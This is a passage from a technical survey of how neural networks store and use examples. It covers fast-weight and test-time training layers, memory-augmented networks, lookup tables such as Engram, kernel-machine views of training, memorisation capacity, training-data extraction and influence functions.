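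The main change Feng and colleagues make is to link each token to the tokens that follow it. Earlier layers mostly linked a token to a value computed from the same token. If a story mentions "Anna Keller", the model stores a link from its activity for "Anna" to "Keller" in the matrix. When "Anna" comes up again, the matrix raises the score of "Keller". They proved that, under simple assumptions, this increases the score of the correct next token and barely affects the others, while linking "Anna" to itself wouldn't help.

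They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They gave two copies the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens, one with fast weights and one without. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks on long texts, the scores were:

| Length of text (tokens) | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fast weights | 96.6% | 88.7% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
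| With fast weights | 96.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 43.9% |

At 64,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gained 2.1 points and Qwen3 with 14 billion gained 2.7. The gains were modest, but both models already had full attention, which can look up exact details. Fast weights helped more in a 4-billion-weight model trained from scratch with only sliding-window attention, raising its score on 8,000-token texts from 9.9% to 26.8%. Feng and colleagues also found that performance improved as they made more layers writable.

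Later work in 2026 has varied both what the model writes and how it learns to write:

- *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's internal state at the next position as the value.
- *Select-TTT* (2026) selects what to write according to the question.
- *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) has all layers share one memory.
- *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) trains the slow weights with later questions about what the model has read.
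- *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, because models trained only to predict the next token can still struggle to retrieve details. It reports average gains of 25% and 8% over ordinary fine-tuning on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks.

### Do the layers look anything up?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, question whether layers that train on key–value pairs work as memories. In one experiment, they reversed the inner loop's updates, so that each step made the fast weights worse at predicting values from keys. They retrained the whole model with this change, and its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the original 16.43. Image models did about equally well with and without the reversal.

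Reversing the step does limited damage because it roughly stores −v instead of v. The language model's inner loss is lower when the output points in the same direction as the value, so reversing the step pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-pair example, the reversed step would return −1.4 and −0.2, and the rest of the network could learn to change the sign. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need a low inner loss, but the reversed matrix contains as much information as the original.

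They also found that taking more inner steps at test time lowered the inner loss but made the model's predictions worse. The slow weights were trained with a fixed number of inner steps, so the mismatch in step count may partly explain the worse predictions.

Replacing the query with the token's own key made no difference either, with a perplexity of 16.18. In an image model, the queries and keys were so different that the fast weights were working on unfamiliar inputs. Both results are odd for a layer that is supposed to look things up, but a layer can do so without a separate query. Feng and colleagues' layers use the same activity to write and to read, and can still find what followed an earlier "Anna".

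Liu and colleagues proved that an inner model's output has the form of linear attention if its last layer is linear, even if the model has several layers and uses momentum. The keys and queries then pass through the earlier layers, which also change as the model processes the input. When they simplified one language model to plain linear attention, its perplexity rose by only 0.87. More elaborate inner models therefore seem to add little to linear attention, which already existed in the 1990s.

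### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Test-time training has had clearer success on problems that come with a few solved examples. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each task has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, so training on other tasks is of limited help.

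In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues trained a language model on each task before it answered. For the grid puzzles in ARC, they trained it on many altered versions of the solved pairs, then had it predict the missing grid. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) reports that this made accuracy on ARC six times as high and raised scores on a set of difficult language tasks by 7.3%.

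*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that test-time training became a dominant approach that year among ARC systems based on language models. One of these systems used a model with only half a billion weights. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) applied test-time training to a very small network on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. Training on the easier version first gave the network a useful starting point, even though only six of the harder version's 120 public evaluation tasks also appear in the easier one.

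*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (November 2026) reported an average score of 31.7 on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks over 22 runs of a system with 4 billion weights. The system first trained on every public task, then on each hidden task's own examples. The score reflects both stages, so it doesn't measure how much the second contributed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes how competitive systems increasingly combine test-time training with artificial data, search and several models, which makes the effect of that training even harder to isolate.

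Training can also move examples from a model's context into its weights. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) fine-tuned TabPFN v2 on 1,000 rows of a table. With only 200 rows in its context, the fine-tuned model then did almost as well as the original did with all 1,000. The paper describes this as needing a fifth as many examples, but that counts only the rows in the context, since the fine-tuning had used all 1,000.

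### Where the learner sits

Goel and colleagues' network first copies its examples into its weights and learns from them later. Most fast-weight systems instead learn as they write to their weights, and reading from those weights takes little more than a multiplication.

| System | What remains after the write | What the read computes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | A sum of outer products | One matrix multiplication |
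| DeltaNet | A linear model, corrected once per pair | One matrix multiplication |
| Test-time training layers, Titans | A small trained model | One pass through that model |
| MesaNet | The sums G and H | A least-squares solution for each query |
| Softmax attention | Every key and value | A weighted average of all the values |
| Goel and colleagues | Every example | Any efficient learner |

The ARC systems also do their learning by gradient descent, before the new grid goes through the model, although the solved pairs are still available in the task.

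MesaNet comes closest to separating storage from learning, since each write only adds to two sums, G and H, and the solver runs at read time. But G and H contain only what least squares needs, so a learner that needs the individual pairs, such as nearest neighbours, couldn't recover them.

Parity shows a limitation of this method. When the keys are all eight three-bit inputs and the values are their labels x₁x₃, G cancels to 0, as the average over a batch of all eight did, so least squares predicts 0 for every input. It would succeed if the slow weights added the product x₁x₃ to each key as an extra entry, but for the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits they would have to add about 10³⁰ products.

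Fast weights could in principle store examples separately. The slow weights could, for instance, give the three parity examples from earlier the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and use each whole example, including its label, as the value. Plain addition would put each example in its own column of W, much as the gradient gate gives each one its own row. Reading with one of these keys would return its example exactly, and later layers could run elimination on the results. A matrix with 128-dimensional keys would have room for 128 examples. The passkey results provide no evidence that training leads the slow weights to use this scheme, even for a single fact the model needs later.

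## Keeping the examples in an external memory

A network can also store examples without changing its weights, by adding each one as a new row in a table. The network doesn't need a gradient to put the example in the right place, so it needs no gradient gate.

### Reading by similarity

Each row i of the table has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. For a query q, the network computes

wᵢ = exp(β s(q, kᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β s(q, kⱼ)) and r = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

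Here s measures similarity, and a larger β puts more weight on the best match. This is the same softmax read that an attention layer uses, applied to a table that can persist across inputs.

We can test it on the three pairs that were too many for a fast weight matrix with two columns. The keys are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and their values are 2, −1 and 1. For the query (1, 0), the dot products with the keys are 1, 0.6 and 0. With β = 10, the exponentials are about 22,026, 403 and 1, so the weights are 98.2%, 1.8% and almost zero. The result is 0.982 · 2 − 0.018 · 1, or about 1.95.

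| Read | With (1, 0), stored value 2 | With (0.6, 0.8), stored value −1 | With (0, 1), stored value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, β = 1 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Table, β = 10 | 1.95 | −0.72 | 0.76 |
| Table, β = 50 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least-squares matrix | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

A large β recovers all three values. A small one blends them, which helps if the network has to interpolate between examples.

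### Neural Turing Machines

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, trained networks to use such a memory by ordinary gradient descent. A controller network reads and writes a matrix M, which had 128 rows of 20 numbers in their experiments. Each row serves as its own key, so the controller can retrieve a whole item by supplying part of it. A write erases some of a row's contents and then adds new ones:

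M(i) ← M(i)(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a.

The controller outputs the vectors e and a, and its outputs also determine the row weights w. Reads and writes involve every row to some degree, so the result changes smoothly with the controller's outputs and backpropagation can train the controller. The controller can also move its focus to a neighbouring row, much as a Turing machine moves its head.

In one task, the Neural Turing Machine had to copy a sequence of random eight-bit vectors. After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, it copied 50 with very few mistakes. At 120, it duplicated one vector, which pushed the later ones back by one place. An LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps its memory in its own activations, failed on sequences only slightly longer than 20. The Neural Turing Machine had learned to write each vector to the next row of its memory, return to the start and read the rows in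 order. One version had only about 17,000 weights, and a larger memory wouldn't have required more.

A network with separate rows may not use them to keep separate examples. In another task, the network had to predict the next bit of a sequence from the previous five. It seems to have used its rows to count how often ones and zeros followed each pattern. These counts are a good summary for that task, but they don't preserve the sequence.

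### Omniglot and shuffled labels

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, used a similar memory to learn new classes from very few examples. They changed the write rule so that new information goes either to the least used row or to the row the network has just read. They trained the network on 1,200 characters from Omniglot and tested it on the other 423. Omniglot's characters come from 50 alphabets, and each character was drawn by 20 people.

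Each episode has five randomly chosen characters, randomly labeled 1 to 5. The network receives 50 drawings one at a time and has to label each one. The correct label arrives only with the next drawing, so the network has to keep each drawing until it can store it with its label.

The random labels force the network to use a memory. A character labelled 3 in one episode may be labelled 5 in the next, so gradient descent can't build a fixed label for it into the slow weights, and the network has to get the label from the current episode. Training used only 100,000 episodes, a tiny fraction of the roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to assign five of 1,200 characters to five labels. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the same reason for shuffling labels in a later design, Matching Networks.

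Santoro and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the network on new characters. The table shows accuracy by how many times a character had appeared in the episode.

| | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 36.4% | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 24.4% | 49.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Feedforward network | 24.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| People | 34.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

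The feedforward network stayed close to 20%, the rate for guessing, so the shuffling worked. The LSTM did better because its activations can hold some of the pairs, so shuffled labels require memory, but not necessarily an external one. The external-memory network beat 20% even on a character's first appearance, apparently by ruling out labels it had already linked to other characters. The human figures come from only nine people, who couldn't look back at earlier drawings.

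In a version with random five-letter labels, the network reached 69.5% accuracy on the second appearance of a character. A nearest-neighbour method using features from a separately trained network reached 51.9%, although it kept every example. When Santoro and colleagues stopped clearing the memory between episodes, the network learned much more slowly with five characters per episode, because the old rows contained labels that were now wrong. With ten characters, it did about as well as when the memory was cleared.

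Other researchers made the memory larger. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) found that a model with a much larger memory did better than other models on Omniglot. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) added a memory of half a million entries to an existing network, which raised its accuracy on an artificial task from 12.2% to 71.3%.

### Matching Networks

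Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, removed the learned write rule. The labelled examples of a new task are the table, and the prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ.

A trained network computes features for the inputs, and a softmax over the cosine similarities between these features gives the weights a. This is a soft nearest-neighbour vote, and training on many small tasks makes the features suitable for it. Raghu and colleagues' NIL reads its examples in much the same way after MAML training.

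Vinyals and colleagues tested it on Omniglot with five or 20 new characters at a time:

| Features | 5 characters, 1 drawing each | 5 characters, 5 drawings each | 20 characters, 1 drawing each | 20 characters, 5 drawings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.7% | 63.2% | 26.7% | 42.6% |
| From an ordinary classifier | 80.0% | 95.0% | 69.5% | 89.1% |
| Matching Networks | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% |

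All three methods had the same examples and compared them by cosine similarity, so most of the improvement must come from the features. The comparison with Santoro and colleagues' 82.8% is less fair, because their network had no convolutional layers and also had to learn what to write to memory.

Performance depends on how closely new tasks resemble the training tasks. After training on Omniglot, Matching Networks reached only 72% accuracy on the ten MNIST digits with one example of each. The Omniglot test used for Matching Networks also differed from the original, in which all the characters come from the same alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) reports that the BPL model had an error rate of 3.3% on the original test, comparable to people's.

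### Looking up text at prediction time

Language models can search stored text in a similar way. In kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019, each key is the model's internal state at some point in a text, and the value is the token that came next. To predict a token, the system finds the stored states closest to the current one, called its neighbours, and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction. For example, if the model gives "Keller" a probability of 1%, the neighbours give it 70%, and the neighbours have a weight of one quarter, the final probability is about 18%.

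Memorizing Transformers (2022) let an attention layer search keys and values from much earlier in a document. Retrieval-augmented generation instead finds relevant passages and puts their text into the context window, where the model can learn from them as from any other input.

A table with an entry for every token can be very large. If each key has 1,024 16-bit numbers, the keys for 300 billion tokens take about 600 terabytes. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trained networks with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights on 300 billion tokens to reproduce the results of searching such a table. This moves the memory back into ordinary weights, so it's no longer possible to find or remove a single entry.

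### Trainable tables

Another line of work trains the table itself. Its rows start with arbitrary numbers, and gradient descent changes them along with the rest of the model, so each row is a sum of updates from all the text that used it, not a stored example. These tables are weights, but the network reads only a few rows at a time.

Product Key Memory, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, greatly reduces the computation needed to search such a table. It builds each key from two halves, each taken from its own short list. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) uses two lists of 128 half-keys, which give 128² = 16,384 rows. A row's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the 16 best rows can be found among the combinations of the 16 best half-keys from each list. A search therefore needs 256 half-key comparisons and 256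 sums instead of 16,384 full comparisons. *Mixture of Chapters* (2026) notes that a successor, Memory Layers at Scale, achieved strong factual gains with almost no extra computation.

Models read the largest tables of 2026 without searching them. In Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the last two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads. At the end of "New York City", for example, the model looks up both "York City" and "New York City". A hash function, a fixed calculation that scrambles its input, turns each phrase into a row number. Different phrases can get the same row, so the model uses eight hash functions for each phrase length. Two phrases that share a row under one function are very unlikely to share one under the others.

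The rows depend only on those few tokens, so the model has to check whether they suit the rest of the text. It computes a key k and a value v from the retrieved rows, compares k with its current state h and adds αv, where

α = σ(h · k / √d).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model normalises h and k first. If the rows don't fit the context, α is close to 0.

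In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. They replaced 17 of its 72 selectable experts with a table of 5.7 billion weights, and also trained a bigger model with a table of 18.5 billion. All three models were trained on the same amount of text and used about the same computation per token.

| Benchmark | No table | 5.7-billion table, same total size | 18.5-billion table |
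|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MATH | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

Reasoning improved more than factual recall, which is surprising for a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to piece together common names and phrases. With the table, the model's fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it. The best result came from giving the table only 20–25% of the weights that are inactive for a given token. A much larger share left too few experts to do the computation that memory cannot replace.

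DeepSeek released a model with this design in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two table modules with 196 billion weights in total. Each module reads 24 rows per token, so at one byte per weight, the model reads about 12 kilobytes per token out of roughly 200 gigabytes. Alibaba's Qwen models use similar tables. The one in Qwen4-Max has 328 billion weights (Guyot, *Qwen4-Max*, 2026). *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) describes a smaller model's 20.5-billion-weight table, which can stay in main memory or even on an SSD. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can start fetching the rows before the model needs them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, keeping a 100-billion-weight table outside the GPU slowed the model by less than 3%.

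In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to zero. The model's score on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. Compressing the tables to about one bit per number also hurt rare facts most. For example, the original model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, while the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist.

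These results show that the finished model depends on its table for facts, but they don't show that a model needs a table to learn facts. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a model of the same size without a table scored only two points lower on TriviaQA. Gradient descent seems to store facts in the table if the model has one, and otherwise in the other weights.

### Choosing between weights and a table

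| | Goel and colleagues' memory layer | Matrix of fast weights | External table of examples | Trainable lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Exact examples | A sum or a fitted model | Whatever the designer puts in each row | Learned vectors |
| Capacity | One example per row | Limited by the size of the matrix | Grows with each new row | Fixed before training |
| Cost of a read | Many passes over the whole grid | One multiplication, or a small computation | A search, which slows down as the table grows | A few rows, however large the table |
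| Removing one example | Needs a replacement | Usually leaves traces | Delete the row | No row belongs to one example |

An external table preserves the examples exactly only if it stores the original data. Santoro and colleagues' network reduced each 400-pixel drawing to a key of 40 numbers. If a later learner might need details that the key leaves out, the table must also store the drawing. Even then, the table takes far less space than the memory layer would.

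A fixed-size memory can save far more space if it doesn't have to be exact. In a DoNews report, Yang (2026) describes a language model, MemT-1.0-Pro, whose memory takes about 1/66 of the storage that full attention's keys and values need for a history of 128,000 tokens. Some systems that search the original text still did better than MemT-1.0-Pro on tasks that require a lot of detailed evidence.

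Deleting a single example is easiest with an external table. In the memory layer, a row of zeros would look like the next row to be filled, so another example would have to overwrite the deleted one. With linear attention, someone who still has the key-value pair can subtract its outer product from the matrix. That doesn't work for the delta rule, because every later correction depended on what the matrix contained at the time. Even with an external table, deleting the row may not be enough, because if a language model trained on the text that kNN-LM stores, its weights may still contain the deleted passage.

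Trainable tables are easier to edit than ordinary weights, but a fact isn't confined to a single row. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote up to 1,000 facts about users into such a table, optimising the edit for each fact independently, and achieved nearly perfect recall. Kellogg points out that rewording a question can change which rows the model reads, and that the model can read some of the edited rows when answering unrelated questions. He also cites a study in which updating only the table preserved more of a model's existing skills than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but taught it less of the new material.

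Combining several examples is harder than finding one. A softmax read returns a weighted average, so reading the three parity examples from earlier with equal weight gives (−⅓, −1, −⅓) with label −⅓, the same kind of mixture as a batch gradient. A network can avoid this by reading one row at a time, but then it needs many reads. Graves and colleagues note that a controller without its own memory can transform only one row per step with one read head, and needs two heads to combine a pair. Elimination with 100 examples of 100 bits needs about 5,000 row additions, so even with two heads it would take thousands of steps.

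Santoro and colleagues' network had the same limit when it estimated a curve from points. The standard method, a Gaussian process, uses all the points in one calculation, but their network could only approximate this with local updates to its memory. Goel and colleagues' network can run the whole calculation because it has as many layers as the learner needs. The simplest practical solution is to keep the examples in an external table and give them to an ordinary program.

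An external table is better when examples change often, when someone may ask for them to be deleted, or when exact details matter. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) explains that the main drawback of putting retrieved text into the context is that it takes up space and the model has to process it again each time. Weights are therefore better for knowledge that rarely changes and that many predictions use. Trainable tables suit the part of this knowledge that short phrases can identify. The memory layer has no clear practical advantage over an external table.

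## Testing whether a trained network stores examples and computes over them

Goel and colleagues built their network to store its training set and learn from it later. Nobody designs an ordinary network to work this way, but gradient descent might still arrive at something similar. An ordinarily trained network would have to pass three tests:

- **Recovery:** someone can recover single examples from the trained weights.
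- **Editing:** changing or removing a stored example changes the network's predictions as it would change a learner's.
- **Combination:** the network combines the examples when it makes a prediction, not already during training.

The parity network from the earlier sections passes all three tests. Dividing a row of W by its last entry recovers the example. For the editing test, reversing all four signs in row 3 changes the third example's label from +1 to −1. The equations then give the subset {2} instead of {1, 3}, so the prediction for (−1, +1, +1) changes from −1 to +1 without retraining. The network also passes the combination test, because W stores the examples separately and the network combines them only during the forward pass.

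### Attention over the training set

The most general argument that ordinary networks already work this way rests on the sum of outer products that training leaves in a linear layer. In the earlier example of two training steps, the first added ½(1, −1, 1) to a layer's weights and the second added −¾(1, 1, 1), so W = (−¼, −1¼, −¼). For a new input x = (1, −1, −1), the layer computes

Wx = (−¼)(1) + (−1¼)(−1) + (−¼)(−1) = 1¼.

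Comparing x with each training input first gives the same number:

½ · [(1, −1, 1) · x] − ¾ · [(1, 1, 1) · x] = ½ · 1 − ¾ · (−1) = 1¼.

The second calculation is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the scaled error signals as values and x as the query.

Irie and colleagues calculated these attention weights for a small network that classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received during training, compared them with each test image, and added up the attention weights for each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the highest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the top digit matched its wrong answer 50–60% of the time and the correct answer about 17–21% of the time. So the attention weights track the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.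 But these totals leave out the error signals, and Irie and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights show only which training inputs the layer combines, not how the result becomes a meaningful output.

Pedro Domingos made a bolder claim about whole networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine predicts with

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ),

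where K measures the similarity between x and a training input, and the numbers aᵢ and b are fixed. Domingos describes this as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and uses it directly for prediction.

The argument follows the output f(x) as the weights w change. If the learning rate is tiny, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ · Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Here L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i, and the gradients are with respect to the weights at time t. Two inputs count as similar if changing the weights affects both outputs in the same way. Adding up the changes in the output over training gives the final output as the starting output plus one term per training example.

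However, L′ᵢ also changes during training. To write the result as a kernel machine, Domingos averages L′ᵢ over time, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), so the coefficient aᵢ depends on x, as he acknowledges in a remark. This seriously weakens the result, because almost any function fits the formula if the coefficients can vary freely with x.

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) conclude that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. They also extend the result to ordinary training steps, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates.

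*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removed that error by following the test input's gradient along the straight line between each set of weights and the next. This generally gives a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. The sum reduces to a single machine if L′ᵢ stays constant, which holds for cross-entropy when the final log-softmax counts as part of the network. Counting log-softmax this way moves the changing error signal into the kernel without removing it. *ExPLAIND* (2025) derives a similar decomposition for AdamW, a common optimiser for language models.

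These identities describe how a network's weights came about, and none of them shows that the network runs a learner on stored examples. To evaluate Bell and colleagues' sum, a computer needs the training set and the weights from every step, and the finished network has neither. The weights (−¼, −1¼, −¼) could also have come from one step on the single example (1, 5, 1) with label −½. The layer would then make the same predictions by the same multiplications, but its "attention over the training set" would involve one example instead of two.

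The error signals also include the results of learning done during training. The second example's coefficient was −¾ because the layer had already learned from the first. If the second example had come first, its coefficient would have been −½. A learner that starts from raw examples could set its own coefficients, or do something other than add up similarities.

### How much a network can store

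The recovery test requires the weights to have enough capacity to store the training set. Researchers usually measure a model's capacity with random data, because a model can't predict random data by finding a pattern.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together take about 48 bits to specify. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, so each person's details took about 24 weights. With 100 appearances, the models stored 1 bit per weight.

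Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits. They measured how much the model shortened a description of the sequences. Their largest eight-layer model in this comparison, with 6.9 million weights, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

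Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures capacity with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trains only an adapter, a small set of weights added to an already trained language model.

| Source | What the model had to store | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
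| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | At least 2 |

These results come from particular training methods, so better training might store more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. They thoroughly tuned the training of tiny one-layer transformers and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. For 45 to 49,920 random facts, the width a model needed to store them grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

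The apparent exponential capacity comes from leaving the embedding table out of the count. This table holds a trained vector for every name and grows with the dataset. Random facts can't be compressed, so weights that grow only as (log N)² can't hold N facts once N is large enough. The table must store a growing share of the facts, and the total number of weights still has to grow at least in proportion to N.

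Practical training leaves far less room per example than these experiments. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have kept more than a tiny part of its training set. Low-quality text further reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the junk. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as much.

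We also can't tell from a model's capacity how it arranges the information. A model can store 48 bits about a person without storing any of the sentences it learned them from. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that their models stored knowledge in a form the models could use to answer questions, rather than as word-for-word copies.

### Getting examples back out

The simplest way to try to recover training text is to give the model the beginning of a training document and let it continue. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, and it produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a prompt of a few words. Famous books probably appear many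 times in web data, in copies and quotations, so the model probably saw this text closer to 1,000 times than once.

Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages, with no text repeated, and tested whether the models could complete a passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage correctly. Models trained on large sets completed some of their training passages, but they also completed almost exactly the same share of passages they had never seen, so these completions came from good prediction rather than storage.

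It's much easier to detect that a passage was in the training data than to recover it. Morris and colleagues tried to identify training passages by their low loss, and scored the guesses with F1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million passages and 0.55 after training on 171 million. In some experiments, the score was as high as 0.97 although no passage could be extracted, so a training example can leave a detectable trace in the weights even when they don't contain a copy of it.

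Image classifiers don't output images, so an outsider has to reconstruct the training images from the weights. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used a theorem about what happens when certain ReLU networks train for a very long time on two classes. The direction of the weights θ approaches a solution of

θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

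where Φ is the network's output. Only examples on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently, have a λᵢ above zero.

Haim and colleagues knew θ and searched for inputs and values of λ that satisfied the equation. One network had about 4.1 million weights and had trained on 500 small colour photographs, so there were about 4.1 million equations for about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The search recovered dozens of recognisable photographs. The search depends only on the weights at the end of training, so averaging over batches is less of an obstacle here than in the memory layer. Haim and colleagues also reconstructed images from networks trained in small batches.

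The conditions were very favourable, though. The network trained for a million passes, its first layer started with unusually small weights, and Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidate images each time. They picked out the best results by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker wouldn't have. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder. Haim and colleagues also checked whether the first layer simply contained the training images, as the memory layer would, and found that at most three or four of its 1,000 units resembled one.

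*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to networks with more than two classes and, if they are trained with weight decay, to networks with standard starting weights. But *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all these attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks.

Researchers also disagree about whether longer training makes the data easier to reconstruct. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks that had trained for longer. Refael and colleagues argue that networks closer to the theorem's ideal end point are harder to attack, because false training sets satisfy the equation too. In their experiments, a search that started further from the real data also ended further from it. Haim and colleagues guided their search with the known range of pixel values, and this prior knowledge may explain much of their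 success.

Someone without access to a language model's training data can sometimes find a substitute for it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and selected public documents whose gradients matched the change. Training on the selected documents gave 80% accuracy on a news classification task, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. The method works even if none of the real documents is available, so it finds data that would have a similar effect, which is less than recovering a training example.

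Ordinary networks therefore only partly pass the recovery test. They can store frequently repeated text, and small networks can contain enough information to reconstruct some of a small training set. A large model trained in a single pass on mostly distinct text fails the test for nearly all its examples. The privacy attacks that captured new examples intact needed weights prepared for that purpose.

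### Removing and changing examples

To test whether a finished network runs a learner on stored examples, we have to edit its weights directly, as we did with row 3 of W. If we instead remove an example from the training set, retrain and compare the predictions, every network passes. The training procedure is itself a learner, so the retrained network gives that learner's predictions for the smaller training set.

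Retraining can show how much a prediction depends on one example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the training images. They found test images that the classifiers got right much more often if the training data included one particular image, usually one that looked very similar. A nearest-neighbour algorithm would behave this way, but so would many methods that fit rare examples during training and then discard them.

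Training thousands of networks is expensive, so researchers estimate the effect instead. *MAGIC* (2025) defines the general task as predicting a model's output directly from the choice of training data. The classic method is the influence function, which estimates that removing an example z changes the weights by

H⁻¹∇L(z).

H contains the second derivatives of the total loss. For a linear model with squared loss, H is Σxxᵀ, which also appeared in the least-squares rule for fast weights. It corrects for overlap between examples.

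A small case shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose we fit ŷ = cx to two examples, both with x = 1 and with labels 1 and 3. The best fit is c = 2, and removing the second example changes c to 1. At c = 2, the gradient for that example is −1 and H is 2, so the influence function predicts a change of −½, half the actual change. If 100 examples had x = 1, the estimate would be off by only 1%. The method is therefore least accurate for the examples the model relies on most, which are the ones that matter for this test.

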